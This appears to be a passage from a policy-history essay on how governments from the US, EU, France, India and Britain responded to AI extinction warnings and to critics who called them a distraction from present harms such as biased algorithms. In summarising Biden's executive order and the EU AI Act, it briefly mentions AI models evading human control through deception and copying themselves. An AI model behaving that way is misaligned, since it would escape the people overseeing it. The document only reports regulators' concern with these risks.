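Buolamwini came away hopeful. In Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, she said the conversation had centred on how AI affects real people, such as Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested Williams in 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his face. She also spoke of biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare. In an interview with WFDD, an American public radio station, she named three other people whom police had arrested after false matches. Wrongful arrests and biased healthcare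 algorithms both reappeared in Harris's speech, but Williams's case was well known by then, and a speechwriter could have found it in the press.

The White House (2023) recorded that officials from Harris's office attended a session with union leaders on 30 June. On 12 July Harris met the heads of ten consumer, labour and civil rights groups, including Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation that later signed the open letter to Sunak.

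Another participant, Alexandra Reeve Givens, put the distraction critique to Harris directly, sixteen weeks before the London speech. Givens ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. She warned that the recent interest in generative AI, and in dangers that powerful models might pose much later, could draw attention away from what AI was already doing to Americans (Givens 2023, *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI*). She made the argument more mildly than most critics, asking the administration to keep up its work on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too". None of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors appears on the list for either meeting.

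According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), the leaders at the July meeting told Harris about scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and warehouse workers whose automated trackers made them skip breaks. But officials had given reporters the same three examples, in almost the same words, before the meeting began. Gaynor (2023) reproduced their note in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*. The groups may have supplied the examples in advance, but the readout is not evidence that Harris learned anything from hearing them.

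Givens told Harris that it was a "false choice" to set protection against innovation, and Harris used the same phrase in London. This does not show that she picked it up from Givens, because the note shows that officials had already written it into their plan for Harris's own remarks in July.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The main rival explanation is that the administration had settled its approach before anyone published an extinction warning. In October 2022 the White House science office, OSTP, released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding set of principles for automated systems. It opened with examples of systems for patient care, hiring and credit that had proved unsafe or biased. It called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that a system is in use, and a human alternative.

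In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering*, Nelson (2022) presented the Blueprint with a list of people such systems had already harmed. Two of the four examples Harris later gave resemble cases on that list, and her career may explain the other two.

| Harris's example in November 2023 | Where it could have come from |
|---|---|
| An old man loses his healthcare plan | Nelson in October 2022, on patients whom a biased algorithm kept from organ transplants; Buolamwini in June 2023, on algorithms that deny care |
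| A partner threatens a woman with deepfakes | Harris's prosecutions of online harassment as attorney general of California; the head of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, who attended the July meeting |
| Facial recognition puts a young father in prison | Nelson, on parents whom police jailed after false matches; Buolamwini, on Robert Williams |
| Disinformation undermines democracy | Harris's part in the Senate's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election |

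Biden and Harris both said that their policy continued earlier work. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) cited the Blueprint and an order he had signed telling his cabinet to root out bias in AI, before his San Francisco guests had spoken. In London, Harris said that October's executive order built on the Blueprint. Givens agreed that the work had begun earlier and praised the administration for having led on AI "before it became a headline".

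The critics do well on two of the four tests of influence, contact and wording. The argument that a threat can be existential for one person is distinctive, and critics had been making it for six months before Harris's speech. In May 2023 Meredith Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms "aren't existential" (Fast Company, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*). The Blueprint doesn't account for Harris's use of the argument. Officials had no reason to call a wrongful arrest existential in October 2022, because hardly anyone was asking them to rank it against the end of humanity. Harris's speech only makes sense as an answer to the extinction warning, and it closely resembles the critics' earlier answer. No record shows where her speechwriters found the argument, but the critics are the most likely source.

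They did not change the government's course, though, because officials already held the view. Givens's requests come closest to an exception. She asked for a policy on the government's own use of AI and for action against discrimination in federally funded programmes and among federal contractors. The administration published a draft of the policy on 1 November, and the executive order dealt with much of her request on discrimination. But according to the note for reporters, officials were already planning the draft policy when Givens asked for it.

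Campaigners still appear to have influenced the United States. According to the White House's *Listening to the American People*, officials prepared the Blueprint through six panel discussions, listening sessions, private meetings and a formal request for information, and the people who took part "played a central role in shaping" it. This may overstate their role, since governments like to flatter the people they consult. Still, it suggests that rights advocates had their largest effect in 2021 and 2022, by documenting harms. The White House was already well informed about biased software by the time others joined these advocates in arguing that extinction warnings were a distraction.

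The change between October 2022 and November 2023 was that the vice president, Kamala Harris, now spoke of threats to the existence of humanity. By the same tests, the people who gave the warning can fairly claim to have influenced her. Harris met the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in early May, and both signed the one-sentence statement later that month. But her concern with cyberattacks and bioweapons could equally have come from national security officials, who worried about both long before ChatGPT. The claim would be stronger if she had mentioned loss of control.

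### The language of Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before Harris spoke. The order is one of the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and calculated each code's share of all the labels in a text. For comparison, they used a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress.

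| Label | Biden's executive order, 2023 | Security commission's report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that Biden's order is risk-based and the commission's report is threat-based. "Risk" alone made up 42.24% of the labels in the order, while the report referred to China 696 times. Harris's speech also fits the risk-based pattern, because she named no enemy and proposed to manage AI with standards and laws.

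The 42% figure does not measure concern about extinction. The label "risk" can apply to passages on biased hiring as well as engineered viruses, so a government worried only about bias could score as high as one worried only about extinction. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found that the order sought to protect national security. Biden's order came closest to the extinction warning in its definition of the most powerful models, whose developers had to report their safety tests. The definition included any model that could evade human control through deception. Harris left out this danger, but the order included it only as one of several technical criteria and made no claim about the fate of humanity.

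Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for the order's language, neither involving the critics. One is that ordinary departments tend to turn alarming problems into routine management, while defence bodies look for adversaries. The other is politics, since most of the texts about threats came from Donald Trump's first term and most of those about risk came from Biden's. They think they have too few documents to be sure of the second. If either explanation is right, Biden's order would probably have read much the same without the claim that the extinction warning was a distraction.

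### Vestager and von der Leyen

Two of the most senior people in the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, responded differently to the warning in 2023. In June Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, told the BBC that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity. Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief* reports that she worried more about discrimination. She feared that a bank deciding on a mortgage, or a town's social services, might use AI to judge people by their gender, colour or postcode when they should be "seen as who they are". She did not expect a United Nations agreement soon and wanted Europe to do what it could "here and now".

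Much like the critics, Vestager ranked present harms above the risk of extinction, but she did not accuse anyone of creating a distraction. She called extinction unlikely without ruling it out, which comes close to rejecting the warnings.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, moved in the other direction. At the G20 summit on 10 September, she said it was telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted politicians to regulate it (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, she warned against underestimating "the very real threats" from AI and then read out the Center for AI Safety's full sentence on extinction (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*).

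By then the distraction critique had been in print for more than five months, and *Nature*, MIT Technology Review and The Conversation had all published versions of it. Von der Leyen did not respond to it. She mentioned disinformation and threats to privacy as problems of the internet, and job changes as a challenge for unions and employers, but she did not mention biased or discriminatory AI. Unlike Sunak, who told people not to lose sleep, she offered no reassurance.

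Taken alone, her speech embraces the extinction warning. She endorsed a text that calls preventing extinction a priority and named no other danger from AI beside it. However, she said the Commission's "number one priority" was to make sure that AI develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", which could cover almost anything. The Commission as a whole is better described as hedging, because three months earlier another of its leading members had put discrimination first, and neither corrected the other.

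Von der Leyen's proposals were no more exceptional than Harris's. She wanted the European Parliament and member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and she suggested a global scientific panel like the one on climate change. She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. A leader fully convinced of the extinction risk might have hesitated to offer this, though start-ups were unlikely to build the most dangerous systems.

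At Bletchley Park that November, von der Leyen was less certain. She told the other leaders that she did not know how close anyone was to machines that can reason (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). Some people said five years, and others disagreed.

### The AI Act before and after the warnings

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the pause letter. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. These are the harms Vestager described to the BBC, so she was defending the Commission's existing position.

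The final Act, which became law in 2024, kept this structure and added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It classes the most capable of these as posing "systemic risk", which it defines by their reach or by foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

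| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in hiring, credit and public benefits | High-risk, with strict requirements | High-risk, with strict requirements |
| General-purpose models | No rules of their own | Duties for all, and more for those with systemic risk |
| Models that escape human control | Not mentioned | One of several systemic risks in the preamble |
| Human extinction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

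The extinction warnings had some influence on the final text of the EU's AI Act. Its preamble includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks, a phrase governments had agreed word for word at Bletchley. It also mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. But the same passage covers harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. The legislators put both camps' concerns on one list and ranked neither above the other, as Kamala Harris had done in London.

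It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused. EU member states had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should deal with general-purpose AI, and the European Parliament approved its own rules for such models in June 2023, three months before von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. Legislators would have had to address these models after ChatGPT anyway, because a law organized by use had no obvious place for a product that people could use for anything. The warnings probably affected the list of systemic risks more than the decision to regulate these models.

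### AlgorithmWatch on who won in Brussels

Some critics think they lost the argument with the Commission. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco firms that met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. AI executives, he argues, do something new by announcing that their product might one day destroy civilization, whereas even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of catastrophe. In his view, the announcement makes the product's current harms seem small and presents the executives as the only people able to control it.

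Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, is his main example of a politician who accepted this. He writes that Commission documents from 2021 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, and that by September 2023 she was repeating the words of the May statement. He adds that she praised American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds later" and pushed to weaken much of the AI Act "a few months later".

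The first half of this holds up well, since von der Leyen's language did change and she took the new words directly from the signatories. The second half leaves out too much. Between the quotation and the remark about voluntary rules, she praised the AI Act as a blueprint for the world and asked Parliament to adopt it quickly. She wanted companies in Europe to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it came into force, not to avoid regulation. If by weakening Kayser-Bril means the Commission's proposal to delay the rules for high-risk systems, that came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

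That delay is nevertheless the best evidence for his side. The rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, while the Commission wanted to postpone those on hiring, credit and benefits. People who expected extinction warnings to push present harms down the agenda could reasonably see this as confirmation. But legislators had scheduled the general-purpose rules to start first when they passed the Act, and the Commission's stated reasons for the delay, late technical standards and the burden on business, were unrelated to extinction.

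Kayser-Bril doubts that company heads planned their strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they noticed that the story worked, and that politicians and journalists probably found it "more relatable than statistical biases". This is a plausible explanation of von der Leyen's speech that doesn't assume anyone deceived her. A single sentence with hundreds of famous signatures is easy to quote, whereas explaining how a credit model disadvantages people from certain postcodes takes several minutes.

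A later episode lends some support to his view that the Commission listens too readily to industry. In a speech on the EU budget, von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, though officials had previously expected this around 2050. The campaign group ICCL filed a freedom of information request asking for the basis of the claim. The National (2025) reports that the sources the Commission eventually produced included statements by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The forecast looks more reasonable now than it may have then, but Huang is a poor authority for it because his company sells the chips used for AI. The forecast is also about capability, and people can accept it without fearing extinction.

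The four tests give opposite results for the two commissioners. Vestager spoke after the critique appeared and agreed with much of it, but the Commission's 2021 proposal fully explains her view. Her examples of mortgages and postcodes are common in discussions of discrimination, and no known contact suggests she took them from the 2023 critics. Von der Leyen moved away from the critique's position after it appeared. The Commission's earlier proposal contained nothing like the signatories' warning, and she repeated that warning word for word within four months. This is strong evidence that the signatories influenced her speech, but much weaker evidence that they influenced the law, most of which the Commission had drafted before they signed the warning.

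## Governments that set the warning aside

Hardly any minister rejected the extinction warning outright in 2023. Margrethe Vestager came close when she called extinction unlikely, but most sceptical officials changed the subject or complained about the tone. France and India both signed the Bletchley Declaration, though their ministers were more interested in what AI could do for their economies. Signing was easy for them because the declaration mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction.

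Despite the signatures, there was also a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" in the discussions at Bletchley, according to *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The commentary contrasts Stuart Russell, who feared extinction, with experts such as Sandra Wachter, who had called extinction warnings science fiction that May.

Governments later set the warning aside more plainly. A French government commission dismissed it in March 2024, and US Vice President JD Vance left it out of a major speech on AI in February 2025.

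### Two reasons to refuse

A government may set the warning aside because it thinks present harms matter more, as the critics argue, or because it thinks safety rules would slow growth, national industry or development. Officials often give both reasons in the same document, so it is rarely possible to tell from their remarks about extinction which one persuaded them.

How a government treats present harms is a better guide to why it set the extinction warning aside. A minister who agreed with Timnit Gebru would stop talking about extinction and demand stricter rules on biased software and data collection, while one who worried mainly about growth would want those rules relaxed too. The test is imperfect because a government can want both fair software and a large AI industry, as France's did.

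### France

About a week after the May statement, a member of the French parliament, Jean-François Portarrieu, told the government that generative AI carried considerable risks "if we lose control". He added that opaque algorithms were already affecting people's access to jobs and credit. In a reply recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said France had to develop its own generative models, and listed a €1.5 billion national strategy and 600 start-ups. He refused to let powerful private interests control the technology and make Europe dependent on them.

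Barrot did not address the loss of control, and on jobs and credit he promised only to balance protecting citizens with encouraging innovation. His silence about extinction proves little, because Portarrieu had not mentioned it. But Barrot was clearly not passing over a distant danger to discuss discrimination.

The government said more about present harms when asked about them in detail. Ménard (2023), in *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*, asked about lost jobs and about a Snapchat chatbot that had reportedly raised no objection to a 13-year-old having sex with a 30-year-old man. Like Portarrieu, Ménard did not raise extinction. The economy ministry answered eleven months later, citing European rules that protect minors online, the AI Act's transparency requirements and €700 million for training workers.

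The fullest French position came from a commission that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up in September 2023. Anne Bouverot, who headed the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, its task was to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution".

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission set aside "horror scenarios" in its report *AI* (2024) and stated that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Few of the 2023 signatories had said that current systems would, since most were worried about later ones. The commission was more careful in its chapter on whether people should fear AI, where it called an existential threat hypothetical and said that such prospects "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It still thought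 they called for vigilance, and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

The commission never presented the danger as a serious possibility, so this counts as a refusal, though a mild one. It also seems to have looked at the warning only briefly. It describes the statement on extinction as signed by 60 experts and celebrities, but cites the pause letter in a footnote. Both texts had far more than 60 signatories.

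The commission had mixed reasons for setting the warning aside. Immediately after dismissing the prospect of human extinction, it listed harms like those the critics emphasized: reproduced stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, copyright breaches, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of technology in a few hands. It also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and that trade unions and researchers would help govern, which is more regulation than one would expect if it cared only about growth.

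Most of the commission's main proposals, however, were about catching up with the United States. It wanted €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund and much more computing power. It estimated that AI could raise France's annual output by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years. It also wanted to scrap some approval procedures for access to health data, which privacy campaigners were unlikely to welcome.

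The commission also warned about losing control, but it was concerned with France's position. It said the country must rise to the challenge or "risk losing control of our future", because the United States and China had made AI central to their national strategies. In Nathan Sears's terms, the argument about the nation had replaced the argument about humanity. The commission expected machines to gradually surpass people in "many, many areas". It described a bad outcome in which democracy weakens, workers feel out of place and a few companies take most of the gains, but it did not include machines escaping human control in that outcome.

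None of this shows that the critics persuaded the commission. The commission cites opinion polls and a RAND study of biological weapons in the footnotes to its chapter on fear of AI, but none of the 2023 critics. Its list of present harms closely matches theirs, but by 2024 anyone who followed AI policy could have drawn up the same list.

### The Paris summit

Bouverot later organized the Paris summit of February 2025 as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. Five days before it opened, she told a parliamentary committee that Macron had decided to hold it after Bletchley, and that the organizers had tried to make the subject more concrete with examples from health, industry, climate and education (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She said they also had a clear economic aim, to raise the international standing of France and Europe in AI. She thought people who tried AI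 would see that it was a practical tool and not science fiction.

The summit did address some present harms. Bouverot announced a coalition on AI's effects on work and the environment, and a foundation to support open data and tools in the public interest. Unions had complained to Rishi Sunak that his summit neglected workers, and the Paris summit gave them some of what they had wanted. But Bouverot did not credit them or any other critic. She also presented France's low-carbon electricity as an advantage for training AI models there, so the environmental programme also suited French industry.

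Another speaker at the hearing, the foreign ministry adviser Julien Nocetti, began by saying that he spoke only for himself. He came closer to the critics' view, saying that disadvantaged "click workers" in the global South feed the data sets that dominant companies exploit.

Some observers welcomed the change of subject for the same reason the critics had given. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) notes that policymakers in Paris moved away from existential risk, and calls this "all to the good" because other harms were more urgent. That was a commentator's reason, and Bouverot had given parliament a different one. The Brookings argument is also weaker now, because it relied partly on there being "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and METR's assessment of Anthropic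 in November 2026 provided some evidence that they were.

Britain had a third reason for not signing the Paris declaration. According to Newsday, a government spokesman said the declaration did not deal well enough with national security. He was asking for more attention to danger, but he did not mention danger to humanity.

### India

India's position in 2023 is harder to classify. In April its technology ministry said it was not considering a law on AI, according to the exam-preparation company Vajiram & Ravi. In November Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and IT, told the Bletchley summit that India saw AI through a prism of "openness, safety, trust and accountability" (ThePrint, *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability*, 2023). According to the government's own account on IndiaAI, he called for safety for users and accountability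 for platforms.

Chandrasekhar was less diplomatic after the summit. Within days, *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit* (Das, 2023) reported his complaint. Storyboard18 reported that at a later conference in Bengaluru, he said he had told the other delegates they were "creating a narrative that is demonising AI". He called AI the greatest invention of the age and said it could achieve in health care, farming and government what would otherwise take decades.

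This is probably the closest any minister came in 2023 to telling those who gave the warning that they were doing harm. But he did not mention extinction, so he may have been objecting to fear of AI in general. His reason was development, which deserves more sympathy than a wish to protect an industry. If AI can diagnose disease where there are few doctors, delaying its use will lead to deaths, more of them in India than in Britain. But the need to use medical AI soon is hardly a reason to ignore the risks of the most advanced models.

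In the same speech, Chandrasekhar demanded stricter regulation, saying that governments "must move away from light touch regulation" and that the time for self-regulation had passed. He said the world had failed for ten years to notice the toxicity and crime on social media, and he wanted a global framework to avoid repeating that mistake with AI. He therefore agreed with the critics about accountability, though he disliked the frightening tone of the debate.

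India went from planning no law to demanding accountability after the critics had published their arguments, so the change passes the test of timing. It does poorly on the other tests because Chandrasekhar gave social media as his reason, cited no critic, and used none of their distinctive arguments.

India hosted the fourth global summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, contrasts this emphasis with the focus on safety at Bletchley. The declaration reflects little of Chandrasekhar's demand for an end to self-regulation, but because it is a joint text, it is weaker evidence of India's own view than his speech.

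The wording suited the Americans. Kratsios (2026), who led their delegation, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among Kratsios's themes, whereas India's Chandrasekhar had wanted a global framework.

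The critics had also tried to reach the New Delhi summit, through Gebru's interview on small, local AI tools. But a preference for voluntary measures is nearly the opposite of what she and her colleagues wanted. The Carnegie Endowment describes a move at the summits from existential risk towards economic opportunity, and later diplomacy has continued in that direction. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026) opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth.

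### Vance in Paris

The clearest refusal by any government came from Vance. He opened his speech to the Paris summit by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He wanted American technology to remain the world's standard, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

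He did not mention extinction. That omission counts as rejecting the warning because he was presenting his government's AI policy at the successor to a summit about catastrophic risk.

Vance was also unreceptive to most of the critics' concerns. He attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation" and complained that the EU's privacy law imposed endless costs on small firms. When he promised AI without bias, his examples were image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. The critics had used "bias" to describe software that turns down job applicants or misidentifies suspects. He condemned surveillance, but only by authoritarian governments.

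Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table", which is almost what the unions had asked of Sunak, though the phrase is too common to suggest that he borrowed it. He also rejected the idea that AI would inevitably automate work away. But his reasons for setting the extinction warning aside were almost entirely growth and national advantage, rather than present harms.

One passage resembles the critics' argument. Vance observed that the people demanding the most regulation often already led the market. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Lazar and colleagues had voiced the same suspicion in 2023, but they recommended precaution, while Vance recommended leaving companies alone. He named none of the critics, and the argument was familiar among start-up investors such as his colleague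 David Sacks.

The evidence of borrowing is better among Vance's supporters. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the speech and repeats Wired magazine's description of the Bletchley summit as a "doom-obsessed mess". Wired had used the phrase to criticise Sunak's priorities, whereas the R Street paper uses it to support deregulation.

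### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration partly returned to AI safety in 2026. A 2 June executive order led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI systems. The administration was keeping the framework confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for its publication in a letter to President Trump dated 9 September.

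On 29 September the president signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Vance, who had not changed his mind about regulation, used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

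Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines for the accord, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

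The name "super intelligence" does not show that the accord accepts the extinction warning, because an executive order signed the same day tells federal agencies to use the term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The accord's audits and board reviews are ordinary management tools that banks also use. Neither its measures nor Vance's remarks at the launch present a danger to humanity as a serious possibility, so the accord is not a hedge against one either. The United States has moved from refusing to discuss safety to discussing it without presenting AI as a danger to humanity.

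The critics wanted binding rules, so they have little reason to claim the accord as a victory. Amba Kak's complaint about the voluntary testing commitments made at Bletchley applies equally to the new ones. Biden's 2023 executive order had at least required some developers to report their safety tests.

The people who gave the warning have a somewhat better claim to have influenced the administration, since Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development in the same month as the accord. But their appeals cannot explain why the administration began to change course, because the June order came first.

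### China

China endorsed more of the international safety agenda than its reputation might suggest. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, accepting that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In 2025 it also signed the Paris declaration, which the United States did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Neither signature shows that China accepted that AI could threaten all humanity. China's presence at the UK summit may also have affected what the others discussed. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the talks on cyberattacks seemed to cover only threats from non-state actors, although officials in Washington were very worried about China itself. None of these accounts connects China's position to the distraction critique.

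### Distraction from benefits

Several officials agreed with the distraction critique that frightening stories about AI were taking up too much attention, but they thought these stories drew attention away from AI's benefits rather than from its present harms.

The clearest example came from Britain, where the previous Conservative government had embraced the warning. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, Labour's minister for AI, told UKTN (2025) that the Conservatives had "spent far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios". She thought this talk had turned the public against AI and hidden its everyday uses. A month earlier, her department had told its AI institute to stop working on bias.

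| Speaker | What fear of AI obscures | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| The critics, 2023 | Harms that existing systems cause | Regulate those systems more strictly |
| Chandrasekhar, 2023 | Benefits for health, farming and government | Agree global rules and hold platforms to account |
| Vance, 2025 | A new industrial revolution | Regulate less and build more |
| Clark, 2025 | Everyday uses that help the country | Talk more about those uses |

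Clark did not credit the critics, and a minister who wants people to adopt AI could easily reach this argument without them. Still, his argument shows a problem with attacking the extinction warning mainly as a distraction. An official can agree that the public has heard too much about doomsday and then talk about hospital chatbots and economic growth instead. The critics' evidence about wrongful arrests and biased lending is much harder to use that way, because a minister who accepts it has to do something about police forces and banks.
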